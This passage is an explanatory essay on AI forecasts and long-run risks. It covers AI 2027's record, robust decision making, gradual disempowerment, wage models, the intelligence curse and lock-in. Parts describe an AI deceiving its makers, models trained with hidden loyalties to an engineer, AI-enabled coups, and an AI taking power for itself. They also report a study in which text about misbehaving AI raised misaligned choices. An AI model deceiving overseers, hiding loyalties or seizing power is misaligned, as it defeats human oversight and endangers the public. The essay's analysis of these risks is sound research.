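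Authors who grade their own predictions choose the standard, decide what vague sentences meant, and know which answer would please them. The choice of standard can change the grade a lot. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can handle ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the AI Futures Project's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project had published, which contained an error. The project also reported that most of its qualitative predictions were on pace, though it conceded that some were already true when it made them. Other predictions can't be graded at all. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can yet measure a model's alignment the way a benchmark measures coding.

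In grading itself, the project published its calculations and chose the averaging method that gave the lower score. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favorable. It put progress about one month behind the scenario but acknowledged that these early predictions were the easiest to verify. A better safeguard against bias is for someone else to do the grading and commit to the standards beforehand. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of his major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and lists the evidence that would change each verdict.

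*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) raised the grade for AI 2027 to between 70 and 90 percent. Part of the rise may come from dropping the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had done poorly. The scenario's political predictions were less accurate than its technological ones. In its mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, but the AI Futures Project saw no sign that this had happened. The scenario's largest numerical error was about how much the public cares about AI, although the AI Futures Project suspects that it chose a poor survey to measure this. *What 2026 Looks Like* also got politics wrong, in its predictions about propaganda. Two scenarios are a small sample, but they suggest that this kind of forecast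 is less reliable about people than about technology.

In November, after studying Anthropic's research for 11 weeks, METR found that the company's models' benchmark scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if that is right, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Three months before, even with the most aggressive version of their model, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent.

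They all now expect that an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, puts the chance somewhat below 50 percent. METR's findings cover one company, and Anthropic redacted much of the underlying material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

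AI's contribution to research was also among the scenario's least accurate predictions in February. The AI Futures Project said then that it had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025, so even steady improvement looked like a delay. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, and to November 2027 in August. He is right to revise his forecast when the evidence changes, but a policy that takes five years to carry out can't depend on a date that moves by two years in eight months.

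### Panels that attach probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gave its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel short descriptions of the world in 2030 under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but transforms little. In the rapid scenario, it outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The moderate scenario lies between them. FRI asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario came closest to the truth. In the first survey, in 2025, the average expert predicted 23 percent for rapid progress, 28 percent for slow and about half for moderate.

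The shares have to add up to 100, so experts can't raise all three at once the way Tetlock's experts did. But the panel's numbers don't show how the world would get from 2025 to rapid progress, or who would be in charge when it arrived.

Forecasting panels have a mixed record too. In FRI's 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other questions) gave it 2.3 percent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal performance in July 2025. The panels underestimated AI progress on this question, whereas AI 2027 overestimated progress in 2025. Respondents to a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* made both kinds of error. They expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025,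 when the actual figure was 81, but their forecast of the leading companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual amount.

### Choosing a policy for many futures

If neither scenarios nor panels can predict which future is coming, a government can look for a policy that works tolerably well in many possible futures. This approach is called robust decision making. Robert Lempert, who also worked on the RAND history workshop, developed it with Steven Popper and Steven Bankes in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts run a proposed policy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and look for the conditions its failures have in common. Then they change the policy to deal with those conditions and test it again.

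RAND researchers used the method with a water agency east of Los Angeles. The agency's plan failed mainly in futures where the climate became drier, less water than expected seeped into the ground, and water imports shrank. The agency looked for cheap ways to guard against that combination without needing to know how likely it was.

"Tolerably" can mean different things. Suppose a government can restrict AI and pay for retraining early, or wait for clear evidence before doing so. The table gives illustrative scores out of 100 for the results. A policy's regret in a given future is how far its score falls below the best score available in that future.

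| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Wait** | 90 | 75 | 15 | 60 | 15 | 40 |
| **Act early** | 60 | 60 | 55 | 58 | 55 | 30 |

Waiting has the better average score, but acting early has the better worst case and the smaller maximum regret. A government that waits gives up 40 points if progress is rapid, while one that acts early gives up at most 30. Suppose early restrictions would also delay valuable medicines, so that acting early scores only 45 under slow progress. Its maximum regret then rises to 45, so waiting has the smaller regret as well as the better average, but acting early still has the better worst case. No calculation can determine which of the three rules to use. A government that could recover from a bad decade might use the average, while one that fears an irreversible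 loss has reason to consider the worst case.

The plain average treats the three futures as equally likely. With the FRI panel's weights, waiting scores about 65 in the original table and acting early about 59. If slow and moderate progress are equally likely, acting early has the higher average score once the chance of rapid progress exceeds 36 percent. A disagreement about that chance therefore affects the choice only if the estimates fall on opposite sides of 36 percent, as 30 and 40 percent do. Two people who estimate 45 and 80 percent don't need to settle their disagreement, because both should act early.

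Robust decision making is most useful when it leads someone to invent a better option. Suppose the government prepares its restrictions now but applies them only when it sees an agreed warning sign, and this policy scores 80, 70 and 50. Its average of 67 is higher than that of either other policy, and its largest regret is 10, but its worst case is slightly lower than that of acting early. Sarma and colleagues suggest possible warning signs, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

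This policy depends on the government seeing the sign in time. If rapid progress happens inside a company before outsiders notice, the policy's score in that future might fall from 50 to 20, which would make its average lower than that of either other policy. METR could measure the acceleration at Anthropic only because the company invited it in.

### Scenarios that bring about what they describe

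A forecast about AI can affect the outcome it predicts by changing what investors, governments and engineers do. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling at a steady rate. Chipmakers built the trend into their shared plans, and each worked to keep up because it expected the others to do so. Moore called the law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

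Critics worry that stories about an AI race will work the same way. The "missile gap" is a precedent. American intelligence estimates in the late 1950s suggested that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful, but the United States went on to build about a thousand of its own.

Vice President JD Vance seemed to refer to *AI 2027* in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays a Guardian report. When Douthat raised the possibility of a pause, Vance asked whether China would pause too. The scenario's writers would rather slow down, but a reader can accept their description of the rivalry and still conclude that his own side has to win.

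Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue in *The Stories We Govern By* that officials consider fewer policies when stories about AI make its course look fixed. They compare one text each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to accelerate technology; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms. They also cite research on national AI strategies in which investments based on a promise create pressure to fulfil it. A close reading of the three texts can show what each leaves out, but it can't show what governments did because of them.

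In the scenario's defence, the companies were racing before anyone at the AI Futures Project wrote about it, and they would have kept racing if the project had stayed silent. A warning can also help prevent what it predicts, if people see where they are heading and change course. Lifland and his colleagues now use their own short forecast to argue for a pause across the industry and then an international agreement. So far the evidence for a self-fulfilling race is weak. The Chinese mobilisation in AI 2027 is the event that an escalating race would most plausibly have caused, and by August 2026 the project could find no sign of it. The scenario may still have hardened opinion in Washington, but nobody has measured that.

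Scenarios might also affect how AI behaves. Language models learn from text, including stories in which AI deceives its makers, and could learn to imitate that behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues found some reason for concern when they trained small language models on different amounts of writing about AI. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45 percent to 9 percent. The AI Futures Project had published a post in July 2025 titled "We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy". The models in the study had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, so the effect might be weaker or stronger in those. If it carries over, developers could add better examples to the training data, and nobody would have to stop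 publishing warnings.

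## How people could lose influence as AI takes over their work

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, people lose control because an AI deceives them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control gradually, without such deception or a sudden takeover. Even if each AI system does more or less what its owner asks, firms, governments and households could give these systems one task after another because they are cheaper or better than people. Eventually, people would have little say in what the economy produces, what governments do or which ideas spread.

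The argument depends on a claim about why institutions serve people. They do so partly because people deliberately pressure them by voting, striking and boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that institutions depend on people, which nobody designed them to do. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to believe them and pass them on. An institution that treats people badly enough loses something it can't do without. Every large society so far has run with this dependence, so the claim is easy to overlook and hard to test.

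### The economy, the state and culture

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 percent of it for over a century. Most people get their money from work, so firms that want that money have to make things working people want. If a freight company replaces its drivers with AI, it pays a software firm instead, which spends much of the money on chips and electricity. The drivers spend less, the cafés along the route earn less, and a slightly larger share of the economy produces things for machines.

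Kulveit and colleagues argue that several pressures push firms to replace people with AI. Managers who insist on approving every decision fall behind rivals whose AI systems decide in seconds. A company can copy a trained AI for the price of the computing power, while a lawyer takes years to train. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff that don't apply to software. The expectation of automation adds to these pressures. A student who thinks AI will do the accounts by the time she graduates studies something else, and employers spend their training budgets on software. The resulting shortage of accountants gives firms another reason to automate.

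Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. People may be richer than they are today, thanks to investments or state payments, but their share of economic power shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy is very rich. AI companies might outbid farmers for land and households for electricity, making food and heating unaffordable while entertainment costs almost nothing.

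Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and run the administration. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist who argued that this need made states more responsive to the people they ruled. A state that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. If AI companies supply most of the tax revenue, a government loses less by neglecting schools. If drones and surveillance systems do the work of the army and police, there is no officer to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. And if AI drafts and interprets the laws, citizens may need an AI to explain them. Elections could continue while ministers ask AI systems what to propose, how to word it and how to interpret existing law.

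The point about soldiers seems stronger than the one about taxes. Democracies already provide for many people who pay little tax, such as children and poor pensioners, but no government has ever held power without people willing to enforce its orders.

People could also lose influence over culture, though this is less obvious. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, stories and customs as things that spread when people copy them. Some spread because they are useful, as recipes are, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. But an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which put a rough limit on the damage. AI systems that write, recommend and read could remove that limit, because an idea could then thrive without doing people any good. These systems could also test thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory before anyone learned to recognise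 the first.

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. But Sydney did little harm, and developers now usually adjust their products to keep it from appearing, so people are still deciding which AI personalities persist. This makes the cultural argument the most speculative of the three.

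People could also lose cultural influence even if their own culture flourished. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and wider audiences than earlier generations, but Indigenous cultures remain marginal within the countries around them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position.

### Why one system may not correct another

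Governments can regulate companies, voters can replace governments, and public opinion can shame both, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence also runs in the opposite direction. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to sway legislators and public attitudes. In the freight example, once the company has no drivers, their union can no longer stop the lorries. The company can spend part of its savings lobbying against a tax on automated firms, and voters may learn about the tax from an AI assistant whose maker would have to pay it. The drivers would then have lost several kinds of influence at once, even though everyone involved could be pursuing an ordinary interest.

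Remedies can move the problem somewhere else. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it makes up for lost wages, but citizens then depend on the state's payments, whereas the state used to depend on their earnings. Daniel, in the first section's example, had this worry about living on a public income. A government with powers to protect people from manipulative AI content could use those powers to decide what people read. Giving voters more direct power over the government would help only if AI hadn't already distorted their opinions.

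Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect the restrictions to work mostly as stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs a firm, the more the firm gains by evading it, and a country that restricts AI on its own may fall behind one that doesn't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

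*Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't estimate how likely this is. It quotes Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, who put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result at 50 percent, and thought most of that danger fell between 2030 and 2040. That number is his own judgement and doesn't follow from the mechanism. The paper shows how each step could follow from the one before, but whether the steps happen depends partly on how much human work AI replaces and how fast.

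### When wages rise and when they collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how machines could replace people at work. The model divides all work into small tasks and orders them by how much computing power a machine needs for each. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot, although people find it easy. As computing improves, machines can do tasks that require more computing power, but only people can do the tasks that are still beyond the machines' limit. The tasks also depend on one another, just as a hospital with perfect scanners still needs someone to treat the patients.

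Automation raises wages by making what machines produce more plentiful, which makes the tasks that only people can do more valuable. It also lowers wages by pushing displaced workers into those remaining tasks. The first effect is larger early in automation and the second is larger near the end, so with a fixed amount of capital, wages rise and then fall.

The model also shows when labour stops being scarce. Let Φ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, in units that do equal amounts of work. Labour earns more than capital only while

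K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

With equal amounts of capital and labour, labour loses its advantage once machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, the threshold is 10/11 of tasks, or about 91 percent. In a simulation of the second case, with tasks that depend heavily on one another, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. From about 83 percent, wages plunge by roughly 85 percent. An economist studying that economy shortly before the peak would correctly find that automation was making workers richer, but that finding would not show that wages were about to fall.

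But capital also grows. As savings pay for more machines, the people who do the remaining tasks become scarcer relative to capital, and their wages rise again. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. The table shows the results of their formulas with the values from their simulations, in which capital can grow by as much as 18 percent a year in the long run. No large economy grows that fast, so the pattern matters more than the exact thresholds.

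| Remaining human-only tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year | Long-run output growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 6% | 12% | 12% |
| 12% | 12% | 18% |
| 20% | 0%, after a collapse | 18% |

In the third row, wages double about every six years, but output grows faster, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. (Korinek and Suh write that labour's share approaches one in this range, but their growth rates imply the opposite.) Workers in that economy would get richer quickly, but Kulveit's relative disempowerment would be well under way.

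All four rows assume that people never run out of harder tasks to move to. If there is a hardest task, perhaps because the human brain has finite computing capacity, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse no matter how much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate this with full automation after 20 years and after 5. Wages grow a little in the slower case and then collapse before automation is complete, while in the faster case they collapse after about three years. By the simulations' values, the wage ends up at about 36 percent of its starting level and stays there while output grows by 18 percent a year. In a fourth scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that machines can't take over for technical, legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse here too, but start growing again around year nine, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce.

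Further assumptions can change what happens to wages. If output also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, capital can't keep up with automation forever. Even in the scenario with 1 percent automation a year, wages then peak after about 10 years, and labour loses its scarcity after 25. But if AI also automates research, productivity can rise so fast that wages recover after a collapse. Korinek and Suh think both forces are likely to matter but leave combining them to others, so the model doesn't show whether wages would eventually rise or fall.

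It also can't show who would become poor, because its single household owns all the capital and collects whatever the workers lose. Suppose instead that workers and owners are separate, and that output grows from 100 to 500 while labour's share falls from 60 to 10 percent. Labour income falls from 60 to 50, and capital income rises from 40 to 450. A family that lives on wages loses a sixth of its income even though the economy is five times as large.

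A tax of about 2 percent on the capital income, perhaps paid out as a citizens' dividend, would make up the workers' loss. Restoring their old 60 percent share would take 250 of the 450 in capital income, a tax of about 56 percent. A small tax could therefore protect people's living standards, but preserving their share of spending, and the influence that comes with it, would require a very large one.

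A government could try to keep labour scarce instead. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic" jobs, such as priest, judge and lawmaker, that a society might reserve for people even when machines could do them. They also calculate what happens in the 20-year scenario if a planner slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. The planner changes nothing until about year 14 and then holds automation back, and wages keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all it could have produced. As this loss grows, a firm or a country would gain more each year by breaking such restrictions, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that temptation to wear them down.

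### The intelligence curse

Some governments already get much of their money without needing most of their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the usual example is a country that depends on oil revenue. Many of them have slow growth, widespread poverty and unaccountable rulers, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could create the same incentives everywhere. Governments and companies invest in people's education and health partly because educated, healthy people produce more, and they would lose that reason to invest if their revenue came from AI instead.

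Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in some respects. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials. Governments would also rely far more on corporate taxes. In 2022 these taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If that share rose towards the levels of dependence seen in oil states, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse was taking hold.

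Norway is the best-known exception. Oil provides about 30 percent of its government's revenue, and its sovereign wealth fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each inhabitant. Yet Norway remains a democracy with generous public services. Drago and Laine give most of the credit to the stable democratic government, honest civil service and working courts that Norway had before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Even in Norway, by one estimate, about half of the oil income that the state meant to collect went to the private sector instead.

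Norway disproves the simple version of the resource curse, in which rulers neglect their people whenever they can. But it tests only part of the AI version. About 70 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue comes from sources other than oil and gas, and people still teach in its schools, police its streets and serve in its army. Norwegian voters kept control of a windfall while their government needed them for nearly everything else, and no country has tested whether voters would keep control if their government could manage without them.

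Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two poorer oil states, also suggest what makes rulers share their money. Both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute much of this kind of difference to the threat of revolt, which gave rulers such as Oman's a reason to buy support with public services. If they are right, Oman is a discouraging precedent, because AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless.

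The resource curse is disputed. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, rejects the idea that growing oil and gas production must crowd out manufacturing, citing Norway, Australia and Chile, among others. Crowding out is a different mechanism from neglect by rulers, but the term "the curse" covers both, and one claim can be false while another is true. A reader of *the intelligence curse an essay series* objects that Norway and Congo, a common pair of examples, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. The reader also finds it implausible that AI would become good enough to do every job and then stop improving before it became dangerous in other ways. The oil comparison is best read as evidence about incentives, showing that a government that doesn't need its people can neglect them, though some governments don't.

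### The case for continued human control

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect people to remain in charge. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the view that it is a separate and potentially superintelligent species. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that calling AI "normal" doesn't mean it is mundane or its effects are predictable, since they call electricity normal too.

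Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process of adopting those products and reorganising work around them. A model that can write a legal brief is of little use to a law firm until someone builds a product that protects clients' secrets, the partners decide who checks the brief, and an insurer agrees to cover mistakes. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects such bottlenecks to spread the effects of AI over decades. He and Kapoor also expect control to become a growing part of people's jobs, with workers specifying what AI should do, monitoring its work and correcting it. In Korinek and Suh's model, those duties would be a long tail of human tasks, and wages could keep rising.

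Unger and Narayanan (2026) write in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that full automation is only one direction AI research could take. They think the field puts too much effort into replacing workers and too little into tools that make teams of people more capable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, also notes that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stalled, or produced tools that need skilled users, institutions would still have their reasons to look after people.

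Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow process, so slow adoption of AI is not enough to refute them, though it gives people more time to notice and respond. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the related point that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't show AI belongs with earlier technologies. The real disagreement between the two sides is about whether a firm that keeps people in control loses to one that doesn't. The answer could differ by industry. Human supervision may pay for itself in surgery or aviation, where a mistake can kill and courts award damages, but it may not in advertising or share trading, where speed is worth a lot and a single error costs little. Liability laws could also change the answer.

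In his July talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. METR's finding that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic makes that exception more pressing. The finding isn't yet evidence against the framework, since faster research at one company doesn't shorten the time a hospital needs to change its procedures. Narayanan also argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

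The newest employment data show fewer openings for young workers and no general loss of jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied records from ADP, the largest American payroll software company, and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to others. Their August 2026 revision puts the gap at 19 percent and traces it to lower hiring, with little or no difference in employment across all ages, according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*. IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reports that in South Korea, employment of people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 in four years. Highly exposed industries accounted for 94 percent of that fall, while workers in their fifties gained 173,000 jobs in them. In France,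 permanent hiring of young people has also fallen more in exposed occupations, but Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found no significant difference in total employment between heavy users of AI and other firms. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) cites a survey in which 46 percent of American adults used language models at work by mid-2025, and a YouGov survey a year later in which only about 3 percent of 1,250 workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. None of this proves that AI caused the gap among young workers. The gap narrows when researchers account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI spread, and the ADP data show larger gaps than national surveys do, as InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026) notes. These figures also can't show whether the young people who weren't hired will find other careers, or whether people are losing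 influence. To measure influence, Kulveit and colleagues would track things like the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes.

### Whether owners and voters need to work

Even if machines did all the work, people might keep control as owners and voters. Heirs and pensioners already live on capital without working, and company directors answer to shareholders who don't work at the company. Retired people also vote, and politicians are wary of cutting their pensions. If every adult owned a share of the AI economy and had a vote, it isn't obvious why anyone would need a job to have influence.

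Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, doubts that owning capital is enough for people to keep their influence. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs, because capital doesn't guarantee power when an economy changes quickly. An investor today can partly avoid the aristocrats' mistake with a fund that buys shares in every listed company, including new ones. But the fund can't buy shares in private companies, and most people own too little for it to replace their wages. Someone would have to give them more, and whether to do that is a political question.

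Ownership is also a legal right, so it gives owners control only as far as courts and police enforce it. Shareholders can direct a company only if they understand roughly what it is doing, which becomes harder when AI systems make thousands of decisions an hour. They could use other AI systems to monitor the first ones, provided the monitoring systems are reliable and act on the shareholders' behalf.

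The pensioners' example only partly supports the voters' side of the argument. Pensioners do well in countries where most other adults work and expect to retire themselves, and where a government that cancelled an election would face strikes and perhaps a mutiny. In a country where hardly anyone worked, the vote would have to protect people without that support. It might do so if people still commanded the police and the army, if the law prevented any one person or company from controlling the AI systems that enforce it, and if citizens could get information from sources the government didn't run. Voters can demand all of this today, while employers and armies still need them. It is much less certain that they could get it after losing that leverage, and by then a small group that controlled the AI systems might be able to seize power outright.

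## How an early outcome could become permanent

A group that seized power with AI would still have to keep it, and no group in history has kept power permanently. Suppose a regime's opponents have a 1 percent chance of overturning it each year. The regime then has about a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of surviving a century and almost no chance of surviving a millennium. If the yearly risk falls to 0.01 percent, its chance of surviving a millennium is about 90 percent. To make a regime or a set of values permanent, AI would have to reduce the yearly risk at least that far and keep it there.

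### Why regimes and values have not lasted

Rulers die, and their successors may want other things. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but she died in 1558 after five years on the throne, and her half-sister Elizabeth outlawed the Mass. Subordinates can defect, as the Romanian army did in December 1989 when it turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu. Rivals can bring down a regime, as a coalition of European powers brought down Napoleon's. Rulers can also change their minds. Mikhail Gorbachev spent his career in the Soviet Communist Party and then gave up its monopoly on power.

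In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove these sources of change. A ruler who feared death might extend his life, upload his mind to a computer, or train an AI to think as he does. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. A regime could also design its citizens so that they all sincerely supported it, and it would then not need secret police. Most future minds will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents might one day choose their children's preferences too.

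Beliefs might stop changing even in a free society. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to edit their own convictions, so a zealot could make himself unable to doubt his religion. Social pressure might lead more moderate people to make themselves unable to doubt whatever views their neighbours consider decent. New inventions, which have overturned many social orders, would become rarer as inventors ran out of things to discover. Rivals might also stop threatening the existing order, either because one power dominated the world or because defending territory became so much easier than attacking it that every power kept what it had.

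Making values permanent also requires an enforcer that doesn't drift. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how a government could build one. The government would write a constitution and train an AI to understand and enforce it. It would give that AI authority over every police and military robot, and store copies in many places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. The working copies would keep learning and might gradually change, so the government would periodically reload the original to check their conduct. MacAskill compares reloading the original to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution. The paper concludes that such institutions could pursue a wide variety of values for at least millions of years.

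By their definition, a feature of the world is locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. A locked-in feature can still change. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, that country's government might change many times over the following centuries, but the range of likely futures could still have narrowed permanently.

A regime doesn't need all these technologies at the start. Leaders who are secure for 10 years can use that time to become secure for another 20, and then for another 40, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each period is twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 5 percent chance of losing power in each. It then has a 36 percent chance of surviving 20 periods, about ten million years in total. If the risk also halves with each period, the chance that the regime never falls is about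 90 percent. The outcome may therefore be decided well before anyone has the means to make a regime permanent.

### Seizing power with an AI workforce

Coup plotters have always needed people to carry out their orders and keep the plan quiet. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine what could happen if AI replaced those people. In Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025), Davidson describes three kinds of takeover. In a military coup, someone subverts the existing armed forces, for example by taking over the software that commands their drones. A private group could instead build its own robot army. Or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the courts and other checks on his power.

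AI systems could also have secret loyalties. Suppose an engineer trains a model to favour him and to hide it, and his company uses that model to build later ones. The loyalty could spread to systems that governments and armies buy. Automated research makes this easier because fewer people see the work. An executive who secretly controlled the 300,000 automated researchers in the AI 2027 scenario could use them without the risk that they would resign in protest or call a journalist.

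A reader of *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI to do it, and can't easily use people to keep it under control. If the AI had goals of its own, it could take power for itself.

A successful coup would not settle the long-run future immediately. A dictator might hand back power or come to want something better. MacAskill thinks such a change is less likely than in an open society, because a dictator never has to listen to anyone who disagrees with him. He also expects people who become dictators to be unusually prone to sadism and narcissism. The regime would still have to deal with the rest of the world. If AI progress became fast enough, a country with a small lead might soon overpower all the others. If several countries remained about equally powerful, a coup in one of them would leave the others free to oppose it.

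### Agreements that AI systems enforce

Lock-in can happen without a tyrant. Two countries on the brink of war would often do better to agree on terms than to fight, but neither can be sure that the other will keep the agreement. Germany, Italy and Japan all signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war, but each had started a war by the end of 1939.

AI could make such a promise binding. Both countries would train their police and military systems to obey the treaty and to refuse any order to break it. Each country would then inspect the other's systems. This would require much better tools than researchers now have for reading an AI's goals from its internal workings. A new president could denounce the treaty, but the police and military systems would still obey it. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle and that both sides might want it because it would spare them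 the damage of conflict.

The inspectors would also have to know they had seen everything. A country with one hidden factory of disloyal robots could sign the treaty and then break it while the other side's army still kept to the terms.

A binding agreement can have an end date. The American Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment to that clause in the meantime. Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. If the drafters had left out the date and had an incorruptible AI to enforce the clause, later Americans could not have removed it. An AI would enforce an expiry date as reliably as the rest of the text, so governments could bind themselves for a dangerous decade without binding later generations.

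Some treaty terms would be hard to undo even after the treaty expired. MacAskill suggests that star systems may be so easy to defend that whoever first owns one can keep it indefinitely. Governments might give star systems to whoever arrives first, auction them, or divide them by some principle, and each rule would favour different people for as long as the stars last. This could become a practical question soon after an intelligence explosion. He estimates that the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way.

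### Competition that nobody controls

The long-run outcome could also be one that nobody chose. Where many kinds of mind compete and reproduce, those that spread fastest end up with most of the resources, even if their advantage is tiny. For example, a group that starts with 1 percent of all resources and grows 1 percent a year faster than everyone else would have half of them after about 460 years and 99 percent after about 920. Gradual disempowerment could be an early stage of this process.

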